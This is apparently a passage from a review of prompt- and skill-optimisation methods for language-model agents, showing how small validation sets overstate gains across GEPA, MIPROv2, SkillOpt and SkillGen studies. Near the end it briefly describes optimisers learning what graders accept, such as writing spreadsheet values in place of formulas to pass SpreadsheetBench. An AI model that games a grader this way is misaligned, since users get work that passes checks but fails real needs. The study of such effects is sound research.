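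Hu and Tang also tested the formula for overstatement on the same runs. Using estimates of candidate quality from the exploratory runs, they calculated that changes accepted in the first round with 16 items should overstate their gains by 9.0 points on average, and the observed average was 9.1. The formula was less accurate for individual settings. For the 1.5B model, it gave 5.9 points on TREC and 7.0 on Banking77, while the observed values were 1.9 and 12.9. They did this analysis after the runs had finished, and it covers only 21 accepted changes. For changes accepted later against an already selected incumbent, the formula gave 9.7 points, while the observed average was 5.2.

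Two other studies support this finding. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measures the bias without an optimization loop. It scores about 100 prompts on full sets of items, then repeatedly draws small validation sets from the stored results and picks the prompt that scores highest on each. With 100 prompts and 100 items, the winner's score was 8.8 points too high on one of three text classification tasks. The bias grew with the number of prompts and was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items. The models included Llama and Qwen models.

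*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) ran a loop with small Qwen2.5 models on maths problems, reusing 40 validation problems to judge changes and checking each decision on 120 fresh ones. The models' answers varied randomly from run to run, and no large improvement was available. Greedy acceptance still kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on the fresh problems. Some changes were probably misclassified, because the fresh-problem check would have a standard error of about 3.5 points with the variance used in the earlier examples. The smallest model also lost 4.9 points of accuracy, but that figure comes from three runs. Hu and Tang's four main settings lost at most 0.6 points on average with 16 items.

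### GEPA and MIPROv2

To check existing optimisers, Hu and Tang used Qwen3.5-4B to solve the tasks and a 27B Qwen model to write the prompts. They first compared GEPA's results at a budget of 1,000 metric calls, each of which scores one answer to one item. The table gives averages over five runs, in points. "Reported" is the gain on the validation set, and "real" is the gain on the 600 held-out items.

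| Task | Reported, 16 items | Real, 16 | Reported, 64 items | Real, 64 | Reported, 256 items | Real, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 24.4 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 3.4 | −0.8 | 1.0 | −0.4 |

With 16 items, about half of the reported gain on TREC was real, but almost none of the gain on Banking77 was. On GSM8K, where the model already got 95% right, validation scores improved even though the prompts were slightly worse. Hu and Tang added the reported gain as a measure after seeing the first eight runs, all with 256 items, but their originally planned measure leads to the same conclusion.

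None of this undermines GEPA's published gains, because Agrawal and colleagues measured them on separate test sets. Their validation sets were also mostly larger, with 300 items for three of the six benchmarks but only 45 for AIME, a maths competition.

The real gains hardly depend on the size of the validation set, because GEPA draws on the same budget of calls for measurement and search. Measuring each prompt that joins the pool takes 256 calls with the large set and 16 with the small one. Within 1,000 calls, GEPA requested only three to five rewrites with the large set, compared with 38 to 45 with the small one.

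The small set therefore allowed about ten times as much search but made it harder to recognise the best prompt. On TREC with 16 items, GEPA had found a prompt at least 4.9 points better than the one it returned. With 256 items, that difference was 0.2 points. The poorer choice seems to have roughly offset the benefit of the wider search.

A longer search did not change this. After 2,250 calls on TREC with 16 validation items, GEPA had collected 91 prompts and reported a gain of 45.0 points, but the real gain was 18.5. With 256 items, it had collected 9 prompts and reported a gain of 17.0 points, and the real gain was 19.0. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicts. The formula covers a single choice among candidates, but GEPA had already used the same validation items to select the prompts in its pool.

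Hu and Tang had MIPROv2 propose 16 instructions and run 24 trials regardless of the size of the validation set, so a larger set didn't mean fewer trials. On TREC, the real gain was 11.4 points with 256 validation items and 5.8 with 16, and it was larger with 256 items in all five pairs of runs. But the larger set required 6,144 scored answers instead of 384, so the comparison doesn't show that a larger set is the best use of a fixed budget.

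On Banking77 with 16 items, MIPROv2 reported a gain of 5.0 points for prompts that were really 1.6 points worse than the seed. A set that small often can't distinguish between the candidates. In three of the ten runs with 16 items, six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the seed.

The task and the model can also affect how well validation scores identify good prompts. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) takes the prompt with the highest validation score from each of ten GEPA configurations and rescores it on 300 test examples. On the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, validation and test scores were almost uncorrelated for both the GPT model and the Qwen model. On the fact-checking benchmark HoVer, the correlation was 0.63 for the GPT model and −0.06 for the Qwen model. These figures are very imprecise because each correlation uses only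 ten prompts. The 0.63, for example, is compatible with a true correlation from about 0 to 0.9.

### Starting from a prompt that already works

A one-sentence seed prompt is easy to improve on. When Qwen3.5-4B started from one in Hu and Tang's own loop, the first round produced 90% to 112% of the final gain. Developers often have a working prompt, so Hu and Tang restarted the loop from the final instruction of one of the model's earlier runs. On TREC, only 5% of rewrites improved on that instruction, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 14 points. On Banking77, 45% improved on it, but only 5% by more than 2 points. Hu and Tang also restarted GEPA from a strong prompt it had found earlier.

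| System and task | Reported, 16 items | Real, 16 | Reported, 256 items | Real, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With 16 items, nearly all of the reported improvement was false. A better starting prompt leaves less to gain, but it doesn't make a small validation set less noisy, so luck accounts for a larger share of any measured gain. Good candidates are also rarer, so a larger share of the accepted ones are useless or harmful but scored well by luck.

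The loop figures combine four planned runs per condition with four that Hu and Tang added after seeing the first results. The planned runs alone showed the same pattern, with a reported gain of 12.5 points on TREC and a real loss of 2.2 points. But the planned runs were too few to show that 256 items led to better instructions than 16 (p = 0.31 on each task). GEPA's real gains also did not differ significantly between the two set sizes.

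### Longer tasks

The largest model Hu and Tang tested had 27 billion parameters, and every task required a single short answer. They tested only instructions that are always in context, so their results do not cover skills that load only for some tasks. They also did not test agents that use tools or write software. Such agents tend to vary more from run to run, which would add noise to every comparison.

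Some evidence on longer tasks comes from Rong He's analysis of public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents edit their own code. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The 39 edits raised the score by an average of 1.1 points each. The system ran each agent only once per task, so some of these repairs and regressions are noise.

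Even so, the best agent's score reached 50%. Rong He simulated the same search with edits that varied in quality but had no effect on average, and the median best score was 51%. The simulation's settings came from the same logs, so it shows only that selecting among edits of mixed quality could produce such a rise. The 50% was also measured on the tasks that guided the search.

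## Validation gains compared with test gains in working optimisers

Hu and Tang's experiments used short questions with one checkable answer. Other researchers have run optimisers on a wider range of work, including research reports, customer service and business workflows, and compared the gain on the validation set with the gain on held-out tasks. In some studies most of the validation gain carried over to the held-out tasks, but in others performance on those tasks did not improve or got worse.

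### Gains that carried over

Microsoft compared SkillOpt's validation and test scores after each pass through the training tasks on three benchmarks (spreadsheet work, search questions and multiple-choice maths) and found that they rose together. It shows this as curves and does not say how much the validation gains overstated the test gains.

On held-out tasks from six benchmarks, GPT-5.5 averaged 58.8% with no skill and 82.3% with SkillOpt's finished skills. Because the baseline had no skill, the gain of 23.5 points includes whatever the starting skill contributed. The average gain over skills that experts wrote by hand was 8.6 points, or 4.7 without the maths benchmark, where the gain was unusually large.

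Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, give fuller numbers for an agent that searches documents and writes a report with citations. They used GEPA to rewrite the agent's two system prompts, one for planning and one for searching. A report scores zero if its answer is wrong. Otherwise its score, up to 1, depends mainly on whether the cited pages exist, are relevant and support the claims. The study used 24 training tasks, 24 validation tasks and 500 test tasks, and no topic appeared in more than one set.

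The average score on the test tasks rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 (95% confidence interval 0.051 to 0.107). The validation gain was 0.202, about 2.6 times as large. Two repeat searches gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the test set, compared with 0.290 and 0.147 on validation. All three searches found a real improvement, but the validation gains overstated it by about 0.03 to 0.16.

Nearly half of the winning prompt text was an answer key, with questions from the training tasks next to their answers. The key could not have caused the overstatement by supplying answers to the validation tasks, because those covered different topics. It also didn't help on the 24 training questions it came from, where the new prompts gained 0.090, about as much as on unseen topics.

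Lumer and colleagues instead blame the choice of a winner from noisy scores on a few tasks. Given how much the gain varied between test tasks, its standard error on 24 tasks would be about 0.065. The excess of 0.123 in the first search is a little under two standard errors, which fits their explanation because GEPA had picked the best of seven candidates.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) followed individual tasks through 19 runs on law, general knowledge, instruction following, maths and privacy. GPT-5 rewrote prompts for two smaller models in up to three rounds. In the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test, so about two thirds of the gain carried over. Of the 12 runs where validation accuracy rose, nine also gained on the test set and the other three each lost one test task.

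This is better than one might expect, given that from the second round GPT-5 also saw validation tasks that its last edit had repaired or broken, with the correct answers. Showing an optimiser the tasks used to score it can greatly inflate the score. When Mitra and Mahmud gave an optimiser test examples as feedback in a diagnostic experiment, accuracy reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% without them.

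Across all the runs, there were 101 repairs and 59 regressions on the test sets, so individual results changed much more than the averages show. In one case, GPT-4.1 Mini had to decide whether a courtroom statement is hearsay, and GPT-5 expanded the one-sentence prompt into a six-step procedure. Validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%. On 49 test tasks, the new prompt made seven repairs and six regressions, for a net gain of one task.

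Mitra and Mahmud also tested whether it helps to tell the optimiser what its last edit fixed and broke. In a small experiment on the hearsay task with GPT-4o-mini, 3.1 training tasks changed outcome per round with this feedback, compared with 5.2 without it. But test accuracy fell by more than five points in both cases.

### Gains that vanished or reversed

In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA and SkillOpt with two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, starting from one-line prompts. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The test sets had 500 and 250 tasks, respectively. All gains in the table are in points.

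| Model and benchmark | Optimiser | Validation tasks | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, MATH-500 | GEPA | 100 | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | GEPA | 100 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek, MATH-500 | SkillOpt | 50 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | SkillOpt | 50 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek, HotpotQA | GEPA | 100 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | GEPA | 100 | 0 (kept the seed) | 0 |
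| DeepSeek, HotpotQA | SkillOpt | 100 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| Qwen, HotpotQA | SkillOpt | 100 | 15.6 | −3.2 |

GEPA's validation gains are measured with a combined score that also rewards correct formatting and completed calls. They are therefore only roughly comparable in size with the test gains, which are measured in accuracy on MATH-500 and in F1 (word overlap with the reference answer) on HotpotQA. Only GEPA's two gains on MATH-500 and SkillOpt's two losses on HotpotQA remained statistically significant after a correction for the eight comparisons.

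The largest validation gain in the table became a loss on test. SkillOpt tried 20 edits to Qwen's HotpotQA skill and accepted one, which raised the validation score from 62.0 to 77.6. With the new skill, the model scored 78.9 on the test set, close to its validation score. But with the one-line starting prompt, it scored 82.2 on the test set, 20 points above SkillOpt's starting score on validation. That gap is far too large to be explained by which 100 questions ended up in the validation set.

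The two gains may differ partly because they were measured from different baselines. SkillOpt measured its validation gain from a minimal starting skill, while Giummarra and colleagues compared the finished skill with the prompt alone on the test set. If the starting skill or the way SkillOpt presented it lowered the model's score, the edit may have recovered points that the model never lost with the plain prompt. The result is still a warning for developers, because the plain prompt did better and they could not have seen this from the validation gain.

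The size of the loss is also uncertain. In an earlier run of the same procedure, SkillOpt wrote a different skill for Qwen, which scored only 0.3 points below the plain prompt.

The cause of the DeepSeek loss is clearer. SkillOpt accepted a rule to include qualifiers and full phrases, so the model might answer "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the reference answer was "8,211". The rule helped on a few validation questions whose reference answers contained the qualifier, but on the test set, answers were longer and scores were lower with the rule in place. This looks like overgeneralisation, although other text in the skill may also have contributed.

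A validation set can also fail to separate a good prompt from a bad one. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) optimised the prompts of three GPT-5.5 agents that debate whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Two optimised versions each solved 16 of 24 validation items, one more than the original prompts. On 120 held-out items, the original prompts scored 53.3%, while one optimised version scored 59.2% and the other 50.8%.

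The held-out scores are noisy too. Repeated runs of the original prompts on 120 items differ by about 3.3 points, and the better version's gain is not significant after correcting for the seven alternatives Ji tried. But that version also gained 5.0 points on another set of 120 items, which makes a real improvement more likely.

### Sixteen learned skills for agents

These problems get worse when tasks take agents many steps, partly because each run costs more, so developers use fewer validation tasks. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces BiPA (Bipartite Attribution), a method that uses agents' logs to measure what an optimiser achieves in this setting, without changing the optimiser.

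They tested GEPA, SkillOpt and SkillAdam, an optimiser that makes small edits and tests them on small batches. The agents ran on either DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash or GPT-6-Luna and worked on three benchmarks:

- Terminal-Bench 2.1 has tasks on a computer's command line, such as repairing a broken environment.
- τ³-bench has customer-service conversations with a simulated customer.
- AutomationBench has business workflows, which count as solved only if the final state passes every check.

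Every optimiser started from the same seed, a public repository's 580-word skill that tells the agent to check its work thoroughly before it claims to be done. Terminal-Bench had nine validation tasks and 18 test tasks. The other two benchmarks had 30 validation tasks each, with 75 test tasks for one and 120 for the other. With Luna on Terminal-Bench, GEPA and SkillOpt returned the seed unchanged, so the 18 runs produced 16 learned skills.

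The table shows how each learned skill's success rate on the test set differed from the seed's, in points. All rates are averages over three runs. The last column is the difference between the seed's best and worst runs.

| Model and benchmark | Seed's success | GEPA | SkillOpt | SkillAdam | Spread of seed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Terminal-Bench | 75.9% | −1.9 | −11.1 | −7.4 | 5.6 |
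| DeepSeek, τ³-bench | 76.4% | −0.9 | +2.7 | −1.3 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek, AutomationBench | 45.0% | −0.8 | −3.3 | −0.3 | 8.4 |
| Luna, Terminal-Bench | 68.6% | seed | seed | +5.9 | 5.9 |
| Luna, τ³-bench | 69.3% | −4.0 | −6.2 | −4.4 | 8.0 |
| Luna, AutomationBench | 37.2% | +4.2 | +5.6 | +6.4 | 5.8 |

The learned skills brought no general improvement over the seed. Their average success rate was 0.1 points higher than the seed's when every test task counts equally, which gives AutomationBench the most influence. It was about one point lower when every skill counts equally.

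Two runs of the unedited seed can differ by four to eight points. Most of the learned skills scored within that range of the seed, and only Luna's SkillAdam skill on AutomationBench beat it by more than the spread between seed runs. The large losses on Terminal-Bench also call for caution, because 11.1 points there is a difference of only two tasks out of 18.

The optimisers' own logs showed much larger gains than the tests did. With DeepSeek, SkillOpt and GEPA logged validation gains of 3 to 17 points. SkillAdam's logged gains totalled 20 to 40 points because it sums the gains from its accepted edits, each measured on a small batch.

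### Replaying the gate with unchanged candidates

To find out how much of these reported gains could be luck, Zhou and colleagues simulated what each optimiser would have reported if none of its edits had changed anything. Their selection replay works like this:

1. They estimate how task difficulty varies across a benchmark, using the seed's results on validation and test tasks. Difficulty here means the probability p that the seed solves a task in one run. They describe its distribution with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b.
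2. They adjust the estimate for each validation task to the seed's record on it. If the seed solved the task in s of n runs, p follows a beta distribution with parameters a + s and b + n − s.
3. They draw a value of p for every validation task and simulate new runs of the seed. Each simulated run plays the part of a new candidate, and there are as many as the optimiser really scored.
4. They apply the optimiser's gate to these fake candidates and write down the gain it would report.
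5. They repeat this 100,000 times for each DeepSeek run and count how often the fake gain is at least as large as the real reported gain.

For DeepSeek on τ³-bench, for example, a is 0.55 and b is 0.19. The mean of the distribution in step 2 is (a + s)/(a + b + n), so a task that the seed solved in all three validation runs has an estimated 95% chance of success on the next run, and one it solved twice has a 68% chance. Most tasks are solved almost always or almost never, so which candidate wins depends on a fairly small number of uncertain tasks.

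Even a single comparison is unreliable. In these simulations, a gate that accepts any candidate that scores higher in one run accepts an unchanged copy of the seed 24% of the time on Terminal-Bench, 39% on AutomationBench and 41% on τ³-bench.

For SkillOpt and GEPA with DeepSeek, 56% to 94% of the replays showed a gain at least as large as the real one. For SkillAdam, the figure was 25% on Terminal-Bench and nearly 90% on the other two benchmarks. With Luna, the figures for SkillOpt and GEPA ranged from 21% to 99%, partly because the seed had only one validation run per task, so Zhou and colleagues tried several models of task difficulty.

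However, every SkillOpt and GEPA run with DeepSeek started from the seed's lowest-scoring validation run, and the replays used the same starting score. The seed's other runs solved one to five more tasks, which is about the size of the optimisers' reported gains. When Zhou and colleagues drew the starting score at random instead, unchanged candidates gained only 0.6 to 2.3 tasks on average. The reported gains on τ³-bench then became hard to explain by selection luck alone, which had a 2% to 17% chance of producing them.

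So the unlucky start matters a great deal, at least on τ³-bench. Running the seed several times before the search would reduce its effect.

The task-by-task results also point to luck. Compared with the seed, the ten skills from SkillOpt and GEPA repaired 12.5% of validation tasks and broke only 2.7%. On the test set, they repaired 8.9% and broke 6.9%. The gate had kept versions that happened to break few validation tasks, and this advantage mostly disappeared on new ones. Even between two test runs of the unchanged seed, 1.9% to 7.8% of tasks changed in each direction.

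### The AutomationBench exception

Luna's three skills for AutomationBench are the main exception, with test score gains of 4.2 to 6.4 points. In single test runs, the GEPA and SkillOpt skills fixed about 15% of the tasks and broke 4% to 8%, a larger difference than reruns of the seed usually produce. Yet their validation scores had risen by only one or two tasks out of 30, and unchanged candidates matched those gains in 21% to 66% of replays.

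A high replay figure therefore means that the validation result cannot distinguish the skill from an unchanged copy, though the skill may still be useful. A strict gate would have rejected GEPA's and SkillOpt's skills here, even though they probably helped.

Zhou and colleagues also ran SkillOpt and GEPA with Luna from a seed that said only "Solve the task." On AutomationBench, success rose from 25.0% to 43.3% with SkillOpt and 44.4% with GEPA, compared with 37.2% for the hand-written seed. SkillOpt's new skill repeated much of the hand-written seed's advice about checking work, but it also told the agent to make changes one at a time, which is likely why it outperformed that seed.

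The share of Luna's write actions (those that change data) that shared a step with another write fell from 48% with the hand-written seed to under 5% with the two new skills. Separate steps can prevent one write from overwriting another, which matters when a task fails unless every check passes. But these were single optimisation runs, and they do not isolate the effect of the rule requiring separate steps from the effects of the other rules added with it.

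DeepSeek's learned skills also put nearly every write on AutomationBench in its own step, but none beat the seed. A rule that helps one model may do little for another, even on the same tasks. When Zhou and colleagues moved DeepSeek's skills to Luna or to another benchmark, only one of nine combinations beat the seed, by 1.9 points.

### What the added rules cost

The learned skills made agents read about 16% more input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) than the seed did. All nine DeepSeek skills cost more, by 8% to 43%. The increase also appeared on tasks the agent solved every time with both the seed and the learned skill, so it did not come from attempting harder tasks.

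Longer skill files explain only part of this. The software that runs the agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, so an extra turn means reading everything again. If the instructions take F tokens and the conversation grows by h tokens per turn, then an attempt with R turns reads:

total input = R · F + h · R(R − 1)/2

A hypothetical agent that starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, adds 1,000 tokens per turn and rereads everything each turn would read 390,000 tokens over 20 turns and 451,000 over 22. That is about 16% more input for 10% more turns. In the recorded runs, 10% more turns went with 14% to 16% more input tokens. Under DeepSeek, extra turns accounted for 73% of the increase and the longer skill text for 21%.

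The optimisers kept adding rules that caused extra turns. Of 59 DeepSeek edits that Zhou and colleagues could compare with the previous version, 58 made the skill longer. The edits added 337 rules. About half were instructions to check something again, and none were instructions to read less. The gates measured only success, so they did not filter out edits that caused extra turns. Accepted edits raised token use by about 10% on average, and rejected ones by about 14%.

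The average success rate hardly changed, so the 16% increase may not be worth paying for. The bill may rise by less than 16%, though, because the count includes repeated text that some providers discount.

### Why some gains carried over

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is how much room the seed left for improvement, which doesn't depend only on its length. A three-word seed worked poorly on AutomationBench, and the optimisers gained 18 to 19 points on the test set. On τ³-bench, the same three words already worked nearly as well as the 580-word skill. The reported validation gains there were 10.0 points for SkillOpt and 6.7 for GEPA, but in single test runs one new skill scored 5.3 points below the seed and the other matched it.

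The same pattern appears on HotpotQA with one-line prompts. Giummarra and colleagues' hand-engineered prompt scored more than two points below the one-line version with both models, so an optimiser probably had little room to improve the one-line prompt. In a pilot that started from a hand-tuned prompt, GEPA returned that prompt unchanged and SkillOpt rejected all 20 of its own edits. Hu and Tang's GEPA runs also gained little when they started from strong prompts.

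The choice of baseline can hide an optimiser's failure to improve on its seed. On AutomationBench, DeepSeek solved 36.4% of the tasks with no skill, 45.0% with the hand-written seed and 41.7% to 44.7% with the skills learned by the three optimisers. All three appear to have gained 5 to 8 points when compared with no skill, but none improved on the seed. This is a reason to give more weight to SkillOpt's gain over expert-written skills than to its much larger gain over no skill.

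Noise and the size of the validation set matter most when the true gain is modest. Giummarra and colleagues estimated how large a gain each DeepSeek run would typically show if all its candidates were useless. They removed the average gain from the per-task differences, flipped the signs at random, and kept the best of as many simulated candidates as the optimiser had tried. Three of the four reported gains were below the typical false gain, and none of those three showed a clear improvement on the test set. GEPA's gain of 6.0 points on MATH-500 was well above the typical false gain of 1.9, and it carried over to the test set.

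A search can find a large true gain even with a very small validation set. In one run by Mitra and Mahmud, GPT-4.1 Mini's new prompt for instruction following helped it solve two more of 14 validation tasks and ten more of 42 test tasks. Lumer and colleagues had only 24 validation tasks, but all three of their searches found improvements of roughly 0.08 to 0.13. In both cases, the validation score led to a better prompt, although it was a poor guide to the size of the gain.

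The kind of feedback an optimiser gets can matter, as well as the number of tasks. In the deep-research study, GEPA normally received separate comments on broken links, irrelevant pages and unsupported claims. When Lumer and colleagues replaced these with a single score, the test result changed from a gain of 0.075 to a loss of 0.021. They ran each version only twice, but a plausible explanation is that the rewriting model can't tell from a low score what to fix. A version of the winning prompt without the answer key achieved a little over half of the gain on 100 test tasks, although that comparison was not statistically significant.

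Finally, an optimiser can learn which answers the grader accepts, and the gain often transfers because the same grader scores the test tasks. On MATH-500, DeepSeek's new GEPA prompt repaired 18 test answers and broke four. In 12 of the repairs, the model had hit its length limit under the old prompt before giving a readable final answer. In the other six, the old answer was mathematically correct but in a form the grader rejected. Giummarra and colleagues found no case where the new prompt had corrected a visible mistake in the mathematics. Similarly, in Ji's study, all seven of the better prompt's repairs were cases where the panel had previously declined to decide, which the grader counted as wrong.

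Such gains are useful if the grader rewards what users need, such as an agent finishing its answer before it runs out of space. But one of SkillOpt's rules for spreadsheets is to write calculated values into the cells instead of relying on Excel to recalculate formulas. That helps on SpreadsheetBench, where the grader reads the cell values, but not in a budget that people keep updating.

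## SkillGen: verified skills that still broke correct answers

Ma and colleagues designed SkillGen to catch harm that an average score can miss. The system runs the same tasks with and without each candidate skill, counts the answers the skill fixes and the answers it breaks, and discards the skill if the net gain is too small. Most of the accepted skills helped on held-out tasks, but a few lowered the score. Ma and colleagues attribute the two clearest cases to overgeneralisation, though luck could explain much of what they saw.

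### How SkillGen writes and checks a skill

SkillGen produces one skill for each combination of model and benchmark. GPT-5.4-Mini does all the analysis and writing, whichever model will use the skill. The procedure has six steps:

1. The model that will use the skill attempts a pool of tasks without one. SkillGen keeps 30% of the pool as a validation set and uses the rest as training tasks.
2. GPT-5.4-Mini writes down a cause for each failed training run and a summary of each successful one. SkillGen groups similar notes, with at most eight groups of failures and eight of successes.
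3. SkillGen pairs failed runs with the most similar successful ones, keeping up to 20 pairs. If both runs are on the same type of task, GPT-5.4-Mini notes what the model did in the successful run but left out of the failed one, such as an intermediate check.
4. From these notes, GPT-5.4-Mini writes a candidate skill that describes the tasks, the procedures that worked and the mistakes to avoid. It can add scripts and reference documents for tasks that need tools.
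5. The model attempts every validation task with the candidate. GPT-5.4-Mini gets an explanation of selected repairs, regressions and remaining failures, and revises the skill. This goes on for up to eight rounds.
6. SkillGen takes the candidate with the largest net gain and applies the gate. If the candidate fails, the model works without a skill.

With m validation tasks, the gate is:

net gain ≥ max{2, 5% of m, rounded up}

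The table applies this to some of the benchmarks, assuming SkillGen uses the full 30% for validation. The last column gives the approximate chance that a single useless candidate passes if, as in the earlier nine-task example, it has a 15% chance of repairing each task and a 15% chance of breaking it.

| Benchmark | Pool | Validation tasks | Net gain required | In points | Useless candidate passes |
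|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | 500 | 150 | 8 | 5.3 | 13% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 150 | 45 | 3 | 6.7 | 25% |
| Mind2Web (web navigation) | 100 | 30 | 2 | 6.7 | 31% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 50 | 15 | 2 | 13.3 | 24% |
| ChemLLMBench (chemistry) | 30 | 9 | 2 | 22.2 | 18% |

The 5% rule matters only when there are more than 40 validation tasks. Below that, the gate requires a net gain of two, which is easier to reach by luck with 30 tasks than with nine. SkillGen also submits the best of up to eight candidates, so the chance of accepting a useless skill is higher than the table shows.

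The validation gain can be too high for two other reasons. SkillGen runs the model without a skill only once on the validation tasks and compares every candidate with that stored result, so one unlucky run makes all eight candidates look better. From the second round on, SkillGen also revises the skills based on validation results, so the validation tasks also serve as training tasks. They may have been among the training tasks from the start. For one model on the chemistry benchmark, the failure analysis covers all 30 tasks in the pool, although 70% of the pool would be only 21.

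SkillGen also runs up to 30 extra checks for regressions on tasks the model had already solved. The gate's formula does not include these checks, and Ma and colleagues do not report the results.

### Results on held-out tasks

The main results cover 80 pairings of eight models with ten benchmark splits. Each model attempted every held-out task once without the skill and once with it. Accuracy rose in 50 pairings, stayed the same in 25 and fell in five. The average gain per model ranged from 3.3 to 10.1 points.

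If the skills had no effect, rises and falls would be about equally common, so 50 rises and 5 falls are strong evidence that SkillGen usually helps. Gains were most consistent on tasks with many steps. All eight models improved on ScienceWorld, and GPT-5.4-Nano went from 29% to 54%. On ALFWorld, 14 of 16 entries improved.

Individual entries are less certain. Going by the listed test set sizes, 14 of the 50 gains were three tasks or fewer. The five losses were also small. Three were one task each, and the other two were two tasks and six tasks.

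The 25 unchanged entries include every case where the gate rejected a skill, because Ma and colleagues count these as zero change. The results therefore describe SkillGen with its gate, and don't show how often the skills it wrote were good. Ma and colleagues also ran some rejected skills on the held-out tasks. On LiveCodeBench, one lowered Qwen-2.5-7B from 25.33% to 16.00%, and another lowered Gemma-4-26B from 83.33% to 80.67%. They mention similar cases on Mind2Web and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, but don't report how many rejected skills would have helped. Some probably would have, since a strict gate would have rejected two of the useful AutomationBench skills that Zhou and colleagues found.

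Revisions did not reliably improve the skills. By the eighth round, the latest candidate averaged 3.1 points below using no skill, while the best candidate so far averaged 8.1 points above it. Ma and colleagues sensibly conclude that SkillGen should keep the best candidate instead of the latest. But both figures come from the validation tasks, and the best candidate was selected for its high score on them, so some of the 11-point difference is the winner's curse. The average held-out gain over the 80 entries was 5.3 points. Comparing this with the 8.1-point validation gain is rough, because the two averages may cover different runs and the held-out average counts rejected skills as zero.

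The figure for the latest candidate does not have this bias, because nobody selected that candidate for its score. This figure suggests that repeated revision often made skills worse, even on the tasks that supplied the feedback. Hu and Tang's loops showed the same pattern.

Ma and colleagues also tested SkillGen on two benchmarks outside the 80 entries. On τ-Bench's retail customer-service tasks, the five models whose skills passed the gate gained an average of 5.3 points. On ChemLLMBench's yield prediction, where the model predicts how well a chemical reaction will work, six models gained an average of 16.1 points. Each of these test sets has only 30 tasks.

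Building a skill took 5.6 million tokens on average, which Ma and colleagues price at about $8.20. The skills also lengthened the average model call by 26%, from 3,589 to 4,537 tokens.

### Skills moved to other models

The gate tests a skill only with the model whose runs produced it. To see whether skills also work with other models, Ma and colleagues exchanged them among six models on four benchmarks, with 100 held-out tasks per benchmark. This gave 120 combinations in which a model used a skill developed for a different one.

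The skill raised accuracy by more than 5 points in 42% of the combinations and lowered it in 30%. The 70% without a loss include rejected skills, which count as no skill and so cannot lower accuracy. When models used their own skills, accuracy fell in five of 80 entries (6%). The two sets of results cover different models and benchmarks, and some of the losses are probably noise. Still, passing the gate with one model seems to be weak evidence that a skill won't lower another model's accuracy.

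The skills that helped other models most came from runs of Qwen-2.5-7B on ALFWorld and GPT-5.4-Nano on ScienceWorld, neither of which was among the strongest models. Since GPT-5.4-Mini wrote all the skills, the difference must come from the runs it learned from and the validation results that guided selection. These transfer results are better than those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that only one of nine transferred skills beat the seed. But their seed was a hand-written skill, which is harder to improve on than no skill.

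### Failures the skills were meant to fix

The failure notes from steps 2 and 3 give some idea of what a written procedure can and can't fix. In ALFWorld, the largest group of Llama-3.1-8B's failures (65 cases) came from starting with a plausible first step but missing a prerequisite. For example, the model skipped turning on a lamp before inspecting an object. Gemma-4-26B failed 110 of 150 ScienceWorld tasks, often because it recognised the kind of experiment but did not carry out the full sequence of steps. A checklist could plausibly help with both kinds of failure.

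In yield prediction, Qwen-2.5-7B failed 27 of 30 tasks. In 13 of the failures, it confused the roles of the chemicals, such as by treating a starting material as a catalyst. In the other 14, its assessment of whether the reaction would work was too superficial. Ma and colleagues think skills help here because they make the model check each chemical's role, not because they add chemistry knowledge.

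Programming was harder to improve. Many of Qwen-2.5-7B's failures on LiveCodeBench came from choosing the wrong approach, such as using brute-force search on a problem that needs a mathematical insight. A general procedure can prompt the model to consider other approaches, but it can't supply the insight.

### Two accepted skills that lowered the score

Ma and colleagues discuss two skills that passed the gate but caused more regressions than repairs. One was for Llama-3.1-8B on ALFWorld's out-of-distribution split, and the other for Mistral-Nemo on yield prediction, which is not among the 80 entries.

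| | Llama, ALFWorld | Mistral-Nemo, yield prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | 255 | 30 |
| Solved without the skill | 172 (67.45%) | 13 (43.33%) |
| Solved with the skill | 166 (65.10%) | 6 (20.00%) |
| Repairs | 51 | 3 |
| Regressions | 57 | 10 |
| Share of earlier successes broken | 33% | 77% |
| p-value (exact paired test) | 0.63 | 0.09 |

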